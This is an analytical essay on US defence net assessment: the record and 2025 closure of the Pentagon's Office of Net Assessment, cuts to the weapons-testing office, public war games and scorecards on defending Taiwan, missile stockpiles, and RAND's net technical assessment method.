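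Silverstein also writes that Marshall argued in one of his earliest studies that the CIA was badly underestimating Soviet military spending, and that Schlesinger promptly used the study to press Congress for more money. The CIA did raise its estimate in 1976, so the finding was at least partly correct. But Schlesinger's enthusiasm is a poor guide to the study's quality, because a Secretary who wants a larger budget will welcome evidence of a strong enemy whether or not it is sound.

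Some of the Office's work was meant to influence only a few people. Eliot Cohen, Marshall's former military assistant, wrote in 2019 that some of the products were well known and "some went to only one or two consumers" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). This may suit a Secretary who wants candid advice, but it leaves few people able to attest to what the Office has achieved.

### Whether the Office exaggerated threats

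Silverstein's main charge was that Marshall kept finding enemies. An unnamed former Pentagon official told him that Marshall had been a leading promoter, until the very end, of the line that the Russians were coming and were ten feet tall. After the Soviet collapse, Silverstein wrote, the Office first turned to North Korea and then, when mass starvation there became apparent, to China. Its findings can be compared with what happened later:

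| Claim, as Silverstein reports it | His objection in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| In a war, North Korean troops could destroy Seoul within ten days (1991) | North Korea was close to collapse | There was no war; North Korea survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 |
| China would soon be able to defeat the United States in a regional conflict (mid-1990s) | China had old weapons and no long-range bombers | China modernised its forces over the next 25 years |
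| China spent about $140 billion a year on defence (a RAND study for the Office) | Other high estimates were less than half of that | The answer still depends on whose prices the analyst uses |

The North Korean claim cannot be tested, because it is about a war that was never fought. Silverstein treats the famine as a refutation, but a country that cannot feed its people may still have thousands of guns within range of Seoul. His account of China was accurate in 1999 but a poor basis for predicting the decades that followed. The Office predicted that change would come "soon", but it took a generation, and a government that had believed the prediction in 1995 might have spent heavily on the wrong weapons.

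The spending figure was seven to eight times the commonly accepted low estimates, which implies that those were about $18 to $20 billion. Pricing Chinese soldiers and ships at American rates gives a much higher total than converting the official budget at the exchange rate. Franklyn Holzman raised the same problem about Soviet conscripts.

Marshall's defenders reply that his job was to warn. In an article published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Krepinevich credits the Office with an early warning about China. If a missed threat does much more harm than a false alarm, an assessor ought to raise some false alarms. For example, suppose Blue can spend 10 to prepare for a threat, and will lose 100 if the threat is real and it has not prepared. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the threat is above 10 per cent, so up to nine in ten of the warnings that justify preparation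 could turn out to be false. But this argument applies to the decision about whether to prepare, not to the estimate of the threat. An assessor who inflates the estimate prevents the official from weighing the possible losses correctly, and if the official then adds a margin for safety, the danger is exaggerated twice.

### Forecasts that are hard to fail

Admirers also point to forecasts by Marshall that came true. According to a profile quoted by The Nation, he told his staff in the early 1980s that AIDS would be much bigger than anyone realised. A Wall Street Journal profile credited him with noticing in 1977 the environmental and demographic crises that were weakening the Soviet system, although Silverstein wrote that Marshall's associates did not recall him expressing such views.

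Successes like these are weak evidence of foresight unless one knows how many other warnings the Office gave. Suppose it sponsored 30 studies a year for 40 years, each containing one warning with a 5 per cent chance of coming true by luck. About 60 of the 1,200 warnings would come true, which would provide enough examples for many admiring profiles. Michael Desch, a political scientist, complained about this sort of admiration in a 2014 article headed "Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall".

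Some of the Office's statements were too vague for later events to contradict. Late in 1989, for example, Marshall argued that high military spending was as urgent as ever, and said he had never seen "so much uncertainty about the future". *Asia 2025*, a Pentagon study that the Office organised in 1999, warned that a strong and stable China would challenge the existing order in East Asia, and that a weak and unstable China might also be dangerous, because its leaders might try to gain support through military adventures. Critics can fairly say that the study hedged, but its forecast would have failed if China had grown strong and left the existing order alone. Instead, China built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea.

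Forecasters can avoid this problem by attaching a probability and a date to each prediction. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An assessor who had given a 70 per cent chance that China would have one of the three largest economies by 2010 would have scored 0.09, or 0.49 if China had stagnated. An assessor who had said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 either way. One forecast proves little, but the average over several hundred would show whether an office forecast more accurately than its critics.

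Marshall's supporters would say that this misunderstands the work. The Office used several scenarios at once so that officials would not rely on a single prediction, and a useful question may have no probability attached. That is a good defense of the scenarios but a weaker one of the diagnoses, because Marshall defined diagnosis as saying how big a problem is and whether it is getting worse. Somebody could check those claims after ten or twenty years.

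Secrecy is the usual explanation for why nobody outside the Office has scored its old assessments. A candid comparison reveals American weaknesses, so the Pentagon can reasonably refuse to publish it while those weaknesses last. But officials with security clearances could have scored old assessments without publishing anything, and the assessments of the US-Soviet balance lost most of their military sensitivity long ago. The declassified summaries of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, the Office's predecessor, are detailed enough for historians to compare findings from one year to the next.

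### Former staff and contractors

The Office was small, with a staff of twelve in 1999, and relied on outside contractors for research. Many of its former staff went on to industry, universities and military think tanks. They jokingly call themselves graduates of "St Andrew's Prep".

The network helped Marshall in 1997, when William Cohen, the new Secretary of Defense, proposed to downgrade the Office. By Silverstein's account, Jim Roche, a former aide to Marshall who had become an executive at the weapons manufacturer Northrop Grumman, led members of Congress and defence executives in opposing the plan. Several newspapers and magazines published sympathetic articles, and Cohen soon gave way. Silverstein thought the episode showed how important Marshall was to the business of military spending. He also reported that Marshall's critics believed his reputation rested on supplying the arms industry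 with arguments.

The events of 1997 show that people in the industry valued Marshall, but not that he wrote his assessments to please them. Roche had worked for him and may simply have admired him. Precision weapons also threatened some established programmes, because an air force that needs two bombs instead of 230 can do the same work with fewer aircraft. The defenders also rightly note that people learned net assessment by working in the Office, so a director who refused to hire his former pupils would have had few experienced people to choose from.

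The arrangement still had a serious drawback: the Office's two most knowledgeable defenders, Krepinevich and Watts, had both worked there, and Krepinevich's think tank later depended on its contracts. A contractor who concluded that the Office's work was poor, or that China was not much of a threat, would have had to tell his main customer so. The New York Times reports that the Office often paid for risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to undertake, and that the work sometimes produced no tangible or immediate result. Both could be equally true of good research and of contracts given to friends, and only careful records can show which is which.

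### Contracts and output after 2015

Marshall retired in January 2015, and Jim Baker, a retired air force lieutenant colonel, took over that May. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, the Washington Post reported at the time that Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the long-term studies the Office was known for.

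In 2016 Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the Office, complained to his superiors about its use of outside contractors. He also thought it was neglecting net assessment itself. The Pentagon suspended his security clearance in 2017 and accused him of mishandling sensitive information. His lawyer called this retaliation for the complaints. One of the contractors was Stefan Halper, an American professor at Cambridge whom the Office paid about $1 million for studies, mostly between 2012 and 2016. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Halper had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia.

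The Pentagon's inspector general examined Halper's contracts and reported in 2019 that the Office had not kept enough documents to show that he had done all the work as the contracts and regulations required. For instance, the Office had not asked him for evidence that he had spoken to the people he named as sources. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had already been asking about the contracts and kept pressing the Office for years afterwards.

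These findings support a charge of poor administration, but they don't show that the Office paid Halper to inform on the campaign. If the Office spent $10 to $20 million a year, Halper's $1 million was 1 to 2 per cent of its spending over those five years. The Secretary should have worried that an office with a dozen employees was giving most of its money to contractors and, as the inspector general had found, could not show what one of them had done.

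On 7 February 2025 Grassley wrote to Pete Hegseth, the new Secretary of Defense, to ask whether the Office was still necessary. Breaking Defense reports that he wanted information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the past decade. He said he remained concerned that the Office was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer". The Blaze's *Hegseth razing Pentagon think tank linked to Crossfire Hurricane*, which shares his view, quotes him on "egregious waste, fraud and abuse" and says the Office neglected its core duty.

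The public record does not show whether the Office was still producing net assessments, which is the most important question in this dispute. The Office certainly produced studies, but a contractor's paper on Chinese shipbuilding becomes part of a net assessment only when someone compares Chinese shipbuilding with American shipbuilding and with what each navy would need in a war. The 2009 directive made the director responsible for developing and coordinating such comparisons. Neither the Office nor its defenders have published the number completed since 2007, though it would reveal very little to a foreign government. Grassley had asked a good question, even if some of his supporters were mainly interested in Halper.

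### Closure and return

Hegseth signed the order on 13 March 2025. He directed the Pentagon to move the civilian staff to "mission critical positions" elsewhere in the department, return the officers to their services and end all of the Office's contracts. He gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the Office in line with Hegseth's priorities. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department remained committed to rigorous long-range assessments.

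The Pentagon justified the closure partly as a saving. Lubin (2025), in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*, reports that Grassley put the saving at more than $20 million a year. He may have overstated it, since the New York Times put the Office's total cost at between $10 million and $20 million. Moving employees to other jobs in the department does not save their salaries, so most of the real saving must have come from the contracts. Even $20 million would cover only about seven minutes of spending under the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027.

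The closure also had a political motive. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks politics at least partly explains it and points to a 14 March message in which the Pentagon accused the Office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025) made the same connection approvingly. The Hill's opinion article *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) called the closure a "vendetta-driven act of self-harm". The Pentagon's message is the strongest evidence of the three, since it comes from the department that ordered the closure.

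If Hegseth only wanted to stop bad contracts, he could have cancelled them, replaced the director and demanded a list of finished assessments. Dispersing the staff did more lasting damage because their experience was hard to replace. The order to rebuild the Office around his priorities also risks limiting what it can tell him. A Secretary is entitled to choose the subjects of assessments, as Schlesinger did, but an office that must also share his conclusions can't warn him that he lacks the means to carry out his plans.

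The plan was due by 12 April. On 24 October 2025, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the Office at a lower rank and with less money. Its position since then is unclear. The Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2025), which the Pentagon's historians had updated a week before the closure, still listed Net Assessment among the principal staff assistants, the senior officials who advise the Secretary directly. The August 2026 edition (Department of Defense, 2026) lists it under former and disestablished positions, gives 13 March 2025 as the end of Baker's tenure, and lists no successor.

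The historians warn that the list is not comprehensive, so a small office could exist without appearing in it. But they do record other changes from the same period, including the demotion of the Pentagon's privacy official on 16 October 2025, and they note when a Secretary abolished and later re-established other posts. Most likely, the Office came back below the rank the list covers, and its head is no longer one of the Secretary's principal advisers. Marshall had told Kissinger in 1973 that net assessment needed to be in the Secretary's immediate office to avoid disputes over authority.

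### The weapons-testing office

Two months after closing the Office, Hegseth cut another part of the Pentagon that reports on American weaknesses. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the testing office in 1983 because it feared that the armed services were buying inadequately tested weapons. Net assessors need the facts this office collects, though it does not do net assessments itself. For example, counting interceptors alone overstates Blue's capability if the missile defence system fails half its tests.

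The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025, limited that office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It says an internal review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* says Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support.

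Reports of the size of the cut vary because they start from different totals. The first two rows below use figures from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and the third comes from Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an American article:

| What is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in the office | 94 | 46 | 51% |
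| Civilians working there | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilian posts authorised, filled or not | 126 | 30 | 76% |

Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports cuts of 74 per cent to the staff and nearly 80 per cent to the budget. The Pentagon could truthfully describe the cut as about half, while its critics put it at three quarters.

The office also watches fewer programmes, 152 instead of 251, according to Lebanon24. Its 82 civilians had about three programmes each, and the current 30 have about five. If the list had stayed at 251, they would have more than eight each. By shortening the list, the Pentagon reduced the apparent shortage of testers without hiring any, much as the invented Blue government could erase its shortfall of brigades by promising less. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the remaining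 staff were overloaded and sometimes lacked the expertise for their assigned programmes.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, replied in October 2025 that the cuts put the oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. On those figures, the lost work would have paid for itself by preventing the waste of 0.4 per cent of that money. Nobody has shown that it did, but cancelling or repairing one programme could easily save more. In *Smith Statement in Response to Hegseth Gutting DOT&E*, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the savings false and said the office had support from both parties. The objections reported so far have come mostly from Democrats and from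 groups that monitor military spending.

In 2026 the testing office removed 25 years of annual reports from public view, and readers now need a department identity card to see them. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use artificial intelligence to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. This concern is reasonable for new reports, since many harmless facts can add up to a revealing picture. It is much less convincing for the old ones, because foreign intelligence services had years to copy them. Lebanon24 also reports that some direct links still worked after the Pentagon removed the pages containing them. The removal mainly affects people who had no reason to keep copies, such as journalists and congressional staff working on a new programme.

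Before Hegseth, President Biden's administration also tried to restrict such reports, but it retreated under public pressure. Test results embarrass the services that want a weapon and the companies that make it. The Stimson Center's article argues that the Pentagon will now have to rely on those services and companies to say whether their weapons work.

Congress had given the testing office more protection than most assessors get. The law requires that the office exist and that its annual reports be published, so Hegseth could not simply close it as he had closed the Office of Net Assessment. But he still controlled how many people worked there, and the department ran the website.

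## 2015 to 2026: public tests of American strategy against its means

The Office of Net Assessment kept most of its comparisons secret, but researchers outside the government have published several in enough detail for readers to check the assumptions. Most of these concern whether the United States could defend Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The United States has no treaty obligation to do so, but in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Congress declared a policy of maintaining the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. Congress did not say how much capacity was needed or promise to use it.

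### RAND's scorecards

In RAND's *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (2015), Eric Heginbotham, Michael Nixon and colleagues compared American and Chinese capabilities in ten kinds of operation, such as attacking air bases, controlling the air and sinking ships. They assessed two scenarios, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a fight over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, for 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. The 2017 assessment was a forecast.

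They graded nine of the operations on a five-step scale, from a major American advantage to a major Chinese one. A side had the advantage if it could achieve its main objectives in the time that mattered and its opponent would struggle to. These grades come closer to measuring a gap than a count of aircraft does, because they start from what each side has to accomplish. For nuclear weapons, they instead assessed whether each country could still retaliate after a first strike.

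The grades for air power reflect China's growing ability to attack American air bases with missiles. China had only a handful of conventional ballistic missiles in range of its neighbours in 1996, and about 1,400 by 2015. Their typical miss distance had fallen from hundreds of metres to as little as five. RAND's *U.S.-China Military Scorecard* calculated that a fairly small number of accurate missiles could close Kadena, the American air base on Okinawa, for several critical days at the start of a war. It projected that by 2017 the United States would probably lack the nearby bases it needed to win control of the air over Taiwan within a week. The United States could still win a longer air campaign, but its ships and troops would be exposed to Chinese aircraft in the meantime.

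American forces had improved too. In 1996 they could have closed the runways of the 40 Chinese air bases nearest Taiwan for an average of eight hours, and by 2010 they could have closed them for two to three days. Heginbotham and colleagues still found that most trends ran strongly against the United States.

China's forces were far from matching America's overall, but they didn't need to in a war close to China's coast. The naval strategist Holmes (2018) made the same point about Taiwan and the Baltic, where a fraction of American forces might face all of an opponent's. If Blue's forces are twice the size of Red's but Blue can send only 40 per cent of them, Blue arrives with a force 80 per cent the size of Red's.

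In the 2015 RAND press release *China's Military Modernization Increasingly Challenges U.S. Defense Capabilities in Asia*, Heginbotham said that the United States probably would not have the resources to prevent all further erosion over the next decade, but could slow it by changing its plans, forces and diplomacy. He did not estimate the cost of closing the gap, and it could not be calculated from the grades. The grades also cannot be added up, because nobody knows how to weigh an advantage in submarines against closed runways.

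### Twenty-four invasions

The designers of a war game have to combine such judgments, because the players need to know who won. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Teams moved their forces in turns that each represented three and a half days, and the designers decided the results of the fighting with rules based on past campaigns and studies of weapon performance.

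CSIS ran the game 24 times with different assumptions. Taiwan lost when it fought alone, but in most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan kept its autonomy. In those runs the defenders lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of people. About 3,200 Americans and 10,000 Chinese troops died in the base scenario, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* (2023).

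The designers drew four conditions for success from these runs. Taiwan's army had to hold its ground, the United States had to enter the war quickly with its own forces, Japan had to let American aircraft fight from its bases, and American forces needed plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. Only the last is mainly about equipment. Japan's permission is a political decision, and the defence of Taiwan could still depend on it even if the budget met every military requirement.

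The share of CSIS runs that China lost is not the probability that an invasion would fail, because the designers chose which cases to run and how often. The Washington Times (2023) reported that China often wins the Pentagon's own games, whose results are secret. The Pentagon may have better information about both sides' weapons, or it may pick harsher scenarios to expose weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell which, but they can at least argue with the CSIS designers about particular assumptions.

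One of these assumptions was that China would invade Taiwan, but it might instead stop ships from reaching the island. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of an event on a later game, the retired Marine colonel Mark Cancian said that many versions of a blockade led to huge convoy battles. A force designed to sink landing craft may not be suited to escorting merchant ships.

### How long the missiles last

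In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), Seth Jones, also of CSIS, used the invasion game to study American stockpiles. American players typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in about three weeks of fighting. They used up the stock of some 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles within the first week. Replacements took nearly two years to build, so factories could supply almost none during the battle.

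Whether a missile stock that runs out in a week is too small depends on how many enemy ships are still afloat. Suppose Blue has 450 missiles and must sink 60 of Red's ships. If each ship takes 5 missiles, Blue needs 300 and has 150 to spare. If Red improves its defences so that each ship takes 10, Blue needs 600 and is 150 short.

The answer also depends on which missiles the analyst counts. The players fired about 4,000 of a related missile, the JASSM, which the Air Force had bought mainly to attack targets on land. In the base scenario, the CSIS designers assumed that its longer-range version could also hit ships. Including the JASSMs gave American players roughly ten times as many missiles of the two types to fire at the Chinese fleet. A reader who doubts this assumption should be less confident that the invasion would fail, and a simple inventory would not have shown that the result depends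 on it.

### What the commissions added

Members of Congress have also tried to get regular comparisons of strategy and means. CSIS's *Shaping U.S. Strategy to Meet America's Real-World Needs* recounts that Senator John McCain tried in the late 1980s to require an annual net assessment from the Joint Staff, the officers who support the Joint Chiefs. Resistance kept the requirement from having much effect. Marshall's work shaped policy, but opponents in the Pentagon and the National Security Council kept it separate from plans and budgets.

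Congress later turned to temporary commissions of former officials and other experts, who had access to classified information. The 2018 commission examined that year's National Defense Strategy, in which the Pentagon planned to defeat one major power while deterring aggression elsewhere. The commissioners found that the United States "might struggle to win, or perhaps lose" a war against China or Russia, and that the budget was unlikely to pay for the strategy. They recommended that defence spending grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation.

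This recommendation does not measure the gap. Five years of such growth would raise a budget of 100 to between 116 and 128, but the commissioners, who called the growth rate illustrative, did not show that 116 would be enough to defeat China or that 115 would not. Representative Adam Smith complained that Pentagon officials refused to state the military risk at different levels of spending, according to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. Lawmakers who faced a flat budget of $733 billion therefore had no way to tell how much capability they would lose without the growth.

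The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024) found that the United States was not prepared for a major war and that China had largely cancelled out the American military advantage in the western Pacific. It recommended forces large enough to deal with China, Russia and other adversaries at the same time, whereas the 2022 strategy had planned for one major war.

That choice changes the requirement more than any estimate of missile accuracy does. If Blue has 110 units and needs 100 for one war and 60 for another, it has 10 to spare if it promises to fight one war and is 50 short if it promises to fight both. The danger that adversaries will act together is real, but its size is disputed. *The Next National Defense Strategy*, published by the US Army War College, cites growing cooperation among adversaries as one cause of a widening gap between American ends and means. It also describes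 them as a collection of autocracies with common interests rather than an alliance, and says Russia has depleted its ground forces in Ukraine.

### Where the methods disagree

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Which capabilities are improving or declining, and how fast | Who would win |
| War game | How the capabilities interact, and which conditions decide the result | How likely each scenario is |
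| Stockpile count | What runs out, when, and how long it takes to replace | Whether the fighting would be over by then |
| Expert commission | Whether budgets and forces fit the declared strategy as a whole | A calculation that others can repeat |

RAND had found most trends moving in China's favour and the commissioners thought the United States unprepared, yet China usually lost the CSIS game. These results are consistent, because the United States could be losing its advantage and still have enough left to win in 2026. It could also use up its missiles in winning and be unable to fight again for years, which would break its promises to other allies even if it kept the one to Taiwan.

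Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies are not independent. Heginbotham worked on both the scorecard and the invasion game. Eric Edelman helped to lead both commissions, and Thomas Mahnken, a member of the later one, had once worked in Marshall's Office. The 2024 commissioners cited public war games when they warned that American munitions might last only three to four weeks, and some anti-ship missiles only a few days. The commission could therefore have passed a mistake in the game's rate of fire on to Congress as its own finding.

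### The misjudgement of 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested forecasts that specialists had made from similar evidence. In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure*, which CSIS published in 2024, Eliot Cohen, Marshall's former military assistant, and the historian Phillips O'Brien reviewed what prominent Western experts on the Russian armed forces wrote and said before the invasion and in its first weeks. Most of these experts thought Ukraine's regular forces would be overwhelmed within days or weeks. Instead, Russia failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine after about five weeks.

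The usual figures gave Russia a large advantage. The first two rows here come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose yearbook Marshall had criticised in 1966. In the third, the Russian figure is the top of an American government estimate from February 2022:

| Measure | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence budget, 2021 | $45.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 9.7 |
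| Active troops | 900,000 | 196,600 | 4.6 |
| Russian troops in or near Ukraine against all active Ukrainian troops | 190,000 | 196,600 | 1.0 |

Cohen and O'Brien thought analysts had paid close attention to Russia's new weapons, published doctrine and reforms since 2008, and had taken large staged exercises as evidence of skill. Analysts gave too little weight to corruption, poor training, weak junior leadership and the difficulty of supplying several advances at once. Many expected the Russian air force to control the sky quickly, although it had little experience of large, complicated operations against working air defences. Cohen and O'Brien did not think better counting would have solved the problem.

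Analysts had studied Ukraine much less than Russia, so their comparison of the two was incomplete. Ukraine's army had been fighting in the east since 2014 and had changed a good deal, but many experts still saw a corrupt and divided country whose government might collapse. The experts were a small community that read and repeated one another's work, and they tended to dismiss the few who doubted Russian strength. Cohen and O'Brien thought the error did practical harm, because a government that expects Ukraine to fall in days has little reason to send it heavy weapons.

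Russia's bad planning partly excuses the specialists' error. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, who study the Russian military, argued in *Not Built for Purpose* (2022) that Russia had designed its peacetime army for a short, intense campaign or for a war after mobilisation. President Putin ordered a huge invasion without mobilising, and units went in without enough infantry. The army might have done better with a plan that suited it. But assessors are supposed to allow for bad planning, as Marshall argued in 1966. Cohen and O'Brien also already knew how the first months had turned out when they wrote.

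It would have been a mistake to lower estimates of Russia's military strength permanently. In the summer of 2023, a Ukrainian offensive that many Western officials hoped would break through to the Sea of Azov failed against prepared defences. Predictions about Taiwan are subject to the same uncertainty. China last fought a large war in 1979, and Taiwan's soldiers have no recent combat experience, so the CSIS condition that Taiwan's army hold its ground rests on evidence at least as thin as the evidence about Ukraine in 2022.

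### The strategy of 2026 and the missing missiles

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued its *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) on 23 January. *Colby's mid-term report card, what it means for India* (2026) lists the strategy's four aims: to defend the American homeland, deter China, get more from allies, and rebuild the defence industry. Military Times' *Trump's new national defense strategy downgrades China threat* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted a "strong denial defense" in the Pacific but did not mention Taiwan in the strategy. European allies were to take "primary responsibility" for their own conventional defence, with limited American support.

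The Stimson Center praised the strategy for acknowledging that the United States was overextended and for being franker than its predecessors about limited resources. Reducing a commitment is a legitimate way to close a gap, but it works only if the government then keeps to the smaller commitment. About five weeks after the strategy appeared, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, defended the strategy before the Senate Armed Services Committee early in the war. His *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy* (Colby, 2026) describes the strategy's principle as "flexible realism", the practical pursuit of Americans' concrete interests. The Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers grill top Pentagon policy official* quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, calling the strategy's brief treatment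 of the Middle East "out of step" with repeated military action against Iran. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, called the strategy "in many respects, already obsolete".

The Iran war used up weapons that the Pentagon would need against China. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports a CSIS estimate that the United States began 2026 with about 2,300 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, and fired between 1,050 and 1,430 of them in the war. That would leave roughly 870 to 1,250. The most advanced Patriot interceptors arrive an average of three and a half years after they are ordered, and THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, take almost four and a half.

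If factories delivered 600 Patriots a year, close to recent output of the advanced type, and the United States kept them all and fired none, it would replace its losses in about 1.8 to 2.4 years. If half went to allies, that would take 3.5 to 4.8 years. Either way, stocks would only return to their early 2026 level, which General Randy George, the army's chief until Hegseth removed him in April, had considered too low. According to CBS, George warned two months before the war that stocks of both interceptors would stay strategically low until 2030.

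In August, Chavez (2026) reported in *Colby pushes back on dwindling stockpile reports amid Southeast Asia tour* that Colby disputed claims that the war had strained American stockpiles and capabilities. The two sides may disagree partly because they count different weapons. Officials told CBS that the United States still had plenty of some offensive weapons, such as guided bombs. A total that included those bombs could look adequate while the United States ran short of interceptors, which bombs cannot replace in defending Kadena from missiles.

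In September Colby gave senators a briefing on the strategy that the law required. PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026) reported that members of both parties found him frustratingly opaque. Roll Call's *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026) reported that much of the meeting concerned Iran. Colby followed the briefing with a 16-page report to the committee, dated 22 September and released six days later.

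The Straits Times' *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift* summarises the Pentagon's claims about Europe. Colby wrote that the campaign to make allies do more "appears to be working", because they were investing more in defence, buying American weapons and strengthening their own arms industries. These are signs of effort, but to show that Europe could take over its own defence, he would have had to compare its forces with what it needs against Russia and with the dates on which American troops might leave. The United States had about 80,000 troops in Europe at the time, and Congress had restricted cuts below 76,000. The purchases could also make the American shortage worse, since allies that order Patriots compete with American forces for the same supply.

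Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, wrote that Colby's report masked depleted arsenals, strategic distractions and a quiet retreat from European defence. The claim about the arsenals has the strongest support, given the estimates of what the war consumed. The retreat is harder to call hidden, because the Pentagon had announced in January that Europe would take the lead. Even if exact stock levels had to stay secret, Colby could have given them to the committee in a classified annex and told the public whether the shortage was growing.

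Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) soon found a more basic problem, which was that the Pentagon had no overall plan for munitions with long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says* reports that the GAO completed the classified study on 24 September, two days after the date on Colby's report, and later released a public version. *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence, 2026) attributes the lack of a plan partly to the fact that no one was responsible for it.

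In one example from the auditors' findings, reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad, the army increased production of 155-millimetre artillery shells after the United States had sent many abroad, but it did not base the increase on the Pentagon's total needs. The auditors warned that such decisions could leave the Pentagon with too much of one munition and too little of another. CSIS estimated the same month that restocking Patriots, THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles might take until the end of the decade or into the 2030s.

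The Pentagon agreed, wholly or in part, with all four of the GAO's recommendations, including one to link production to requirements and another to put an office in charge. Until it carries them out, neither Colby nor his critics can say how many interceptors the strategy needs, though they can argue about how many are left.

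## The 2020s: proposals to assess AI this way

By 2026, analysts had spent about five years adapting net assessment to individual technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Most wanted to know whether the United States was ahead of China. Far fewer have asked whether an organisation that promises to make AI safe has the means to do it, and the method needs some changes before analysts can use it to answer that question.

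### RAND's net technical assessment

*Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) describes a method that RAND developed for the Pentagon's research and engineering office and applied 17 times in 18 months. Net assessors usually start from a military problem and ask which technologies would matter. The RAND team started from a technology that both the United States and a competitor already considered important, because forecasting every technology at once would have introduced too much error.

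Technical experts first divided each field into three to twelve technologies that might be achievable within 20 years. They reported how mature each one was, how fast it was improving and what was holding it back. RAND then compared countries on four measures: highly cited scientific papers, patents adjusted for quality, the number of organisations active in the field, and how closely they worked together.

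Next came a one-day workshop for military officers, strategists, engineers and regional specialists. They considered three scenarios: everyday rivalry between great powers, hostile acts short of war against an American partner, and a major war. They proposed uses for the technologies in each scenario and gave every use two scores:

| Score | Military advantage | Time needed to develop and field it |
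|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never; physically impossible |
| 1 | Limited, with no direct effect | Unlikely within 20 years |
| 2 | Convenient | 10–20 years |
| 3 | Beneficial | 5–10 years |
| 4 | Critical | Within the Pentagon's current multi-year budget plan |
| 5 | Changes how the American military operates | 1–2 years |

When scores varied widely, participants explained their reasons and voted again. An average alone would hide these disagreements. If three people score a use at 5 and three score it at 1, the average is 3, the same as if all six had chosen 3.

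Several weeks later, intelligence officials reviewed the draft findings in a two-hour video conference. Schmid and colleagues added this step to avoid repeating RAND's mistake about Soviet bombers.

Their published example is quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that reveals any attempt to intercept them. China was the clear leader and had demonstrated the technique by satellite and over optical fibre. The quantum assessment counted 1,092 Chinese research units that published papers between 2016 and 2020, against 523 in the United States, and 201 Chinese organisations with patents, against 59. But the workshop participants saw little military use for it. The technique protects a signal from interception but does not stop an enemy from degrading it, and armed forces have good alternatives, such as giving both ends of a link the same secret key. The assessors concluded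 that China's lead would have little effect on American strategy in the near or medium term.

A count of papers and patents would have shown the United States well behind, but the workshop suggested that it had little need to catch up. This was still an easy test of the method. The National Security Agency does not support the technique for national security systems, and a Pentagon advisory board had judged it unready for military use in 2019. Schmid and colleagues chose the example because the findings were already public. The result would be stronger evidence for the method if it had contradicted what officials believed and later proved right.

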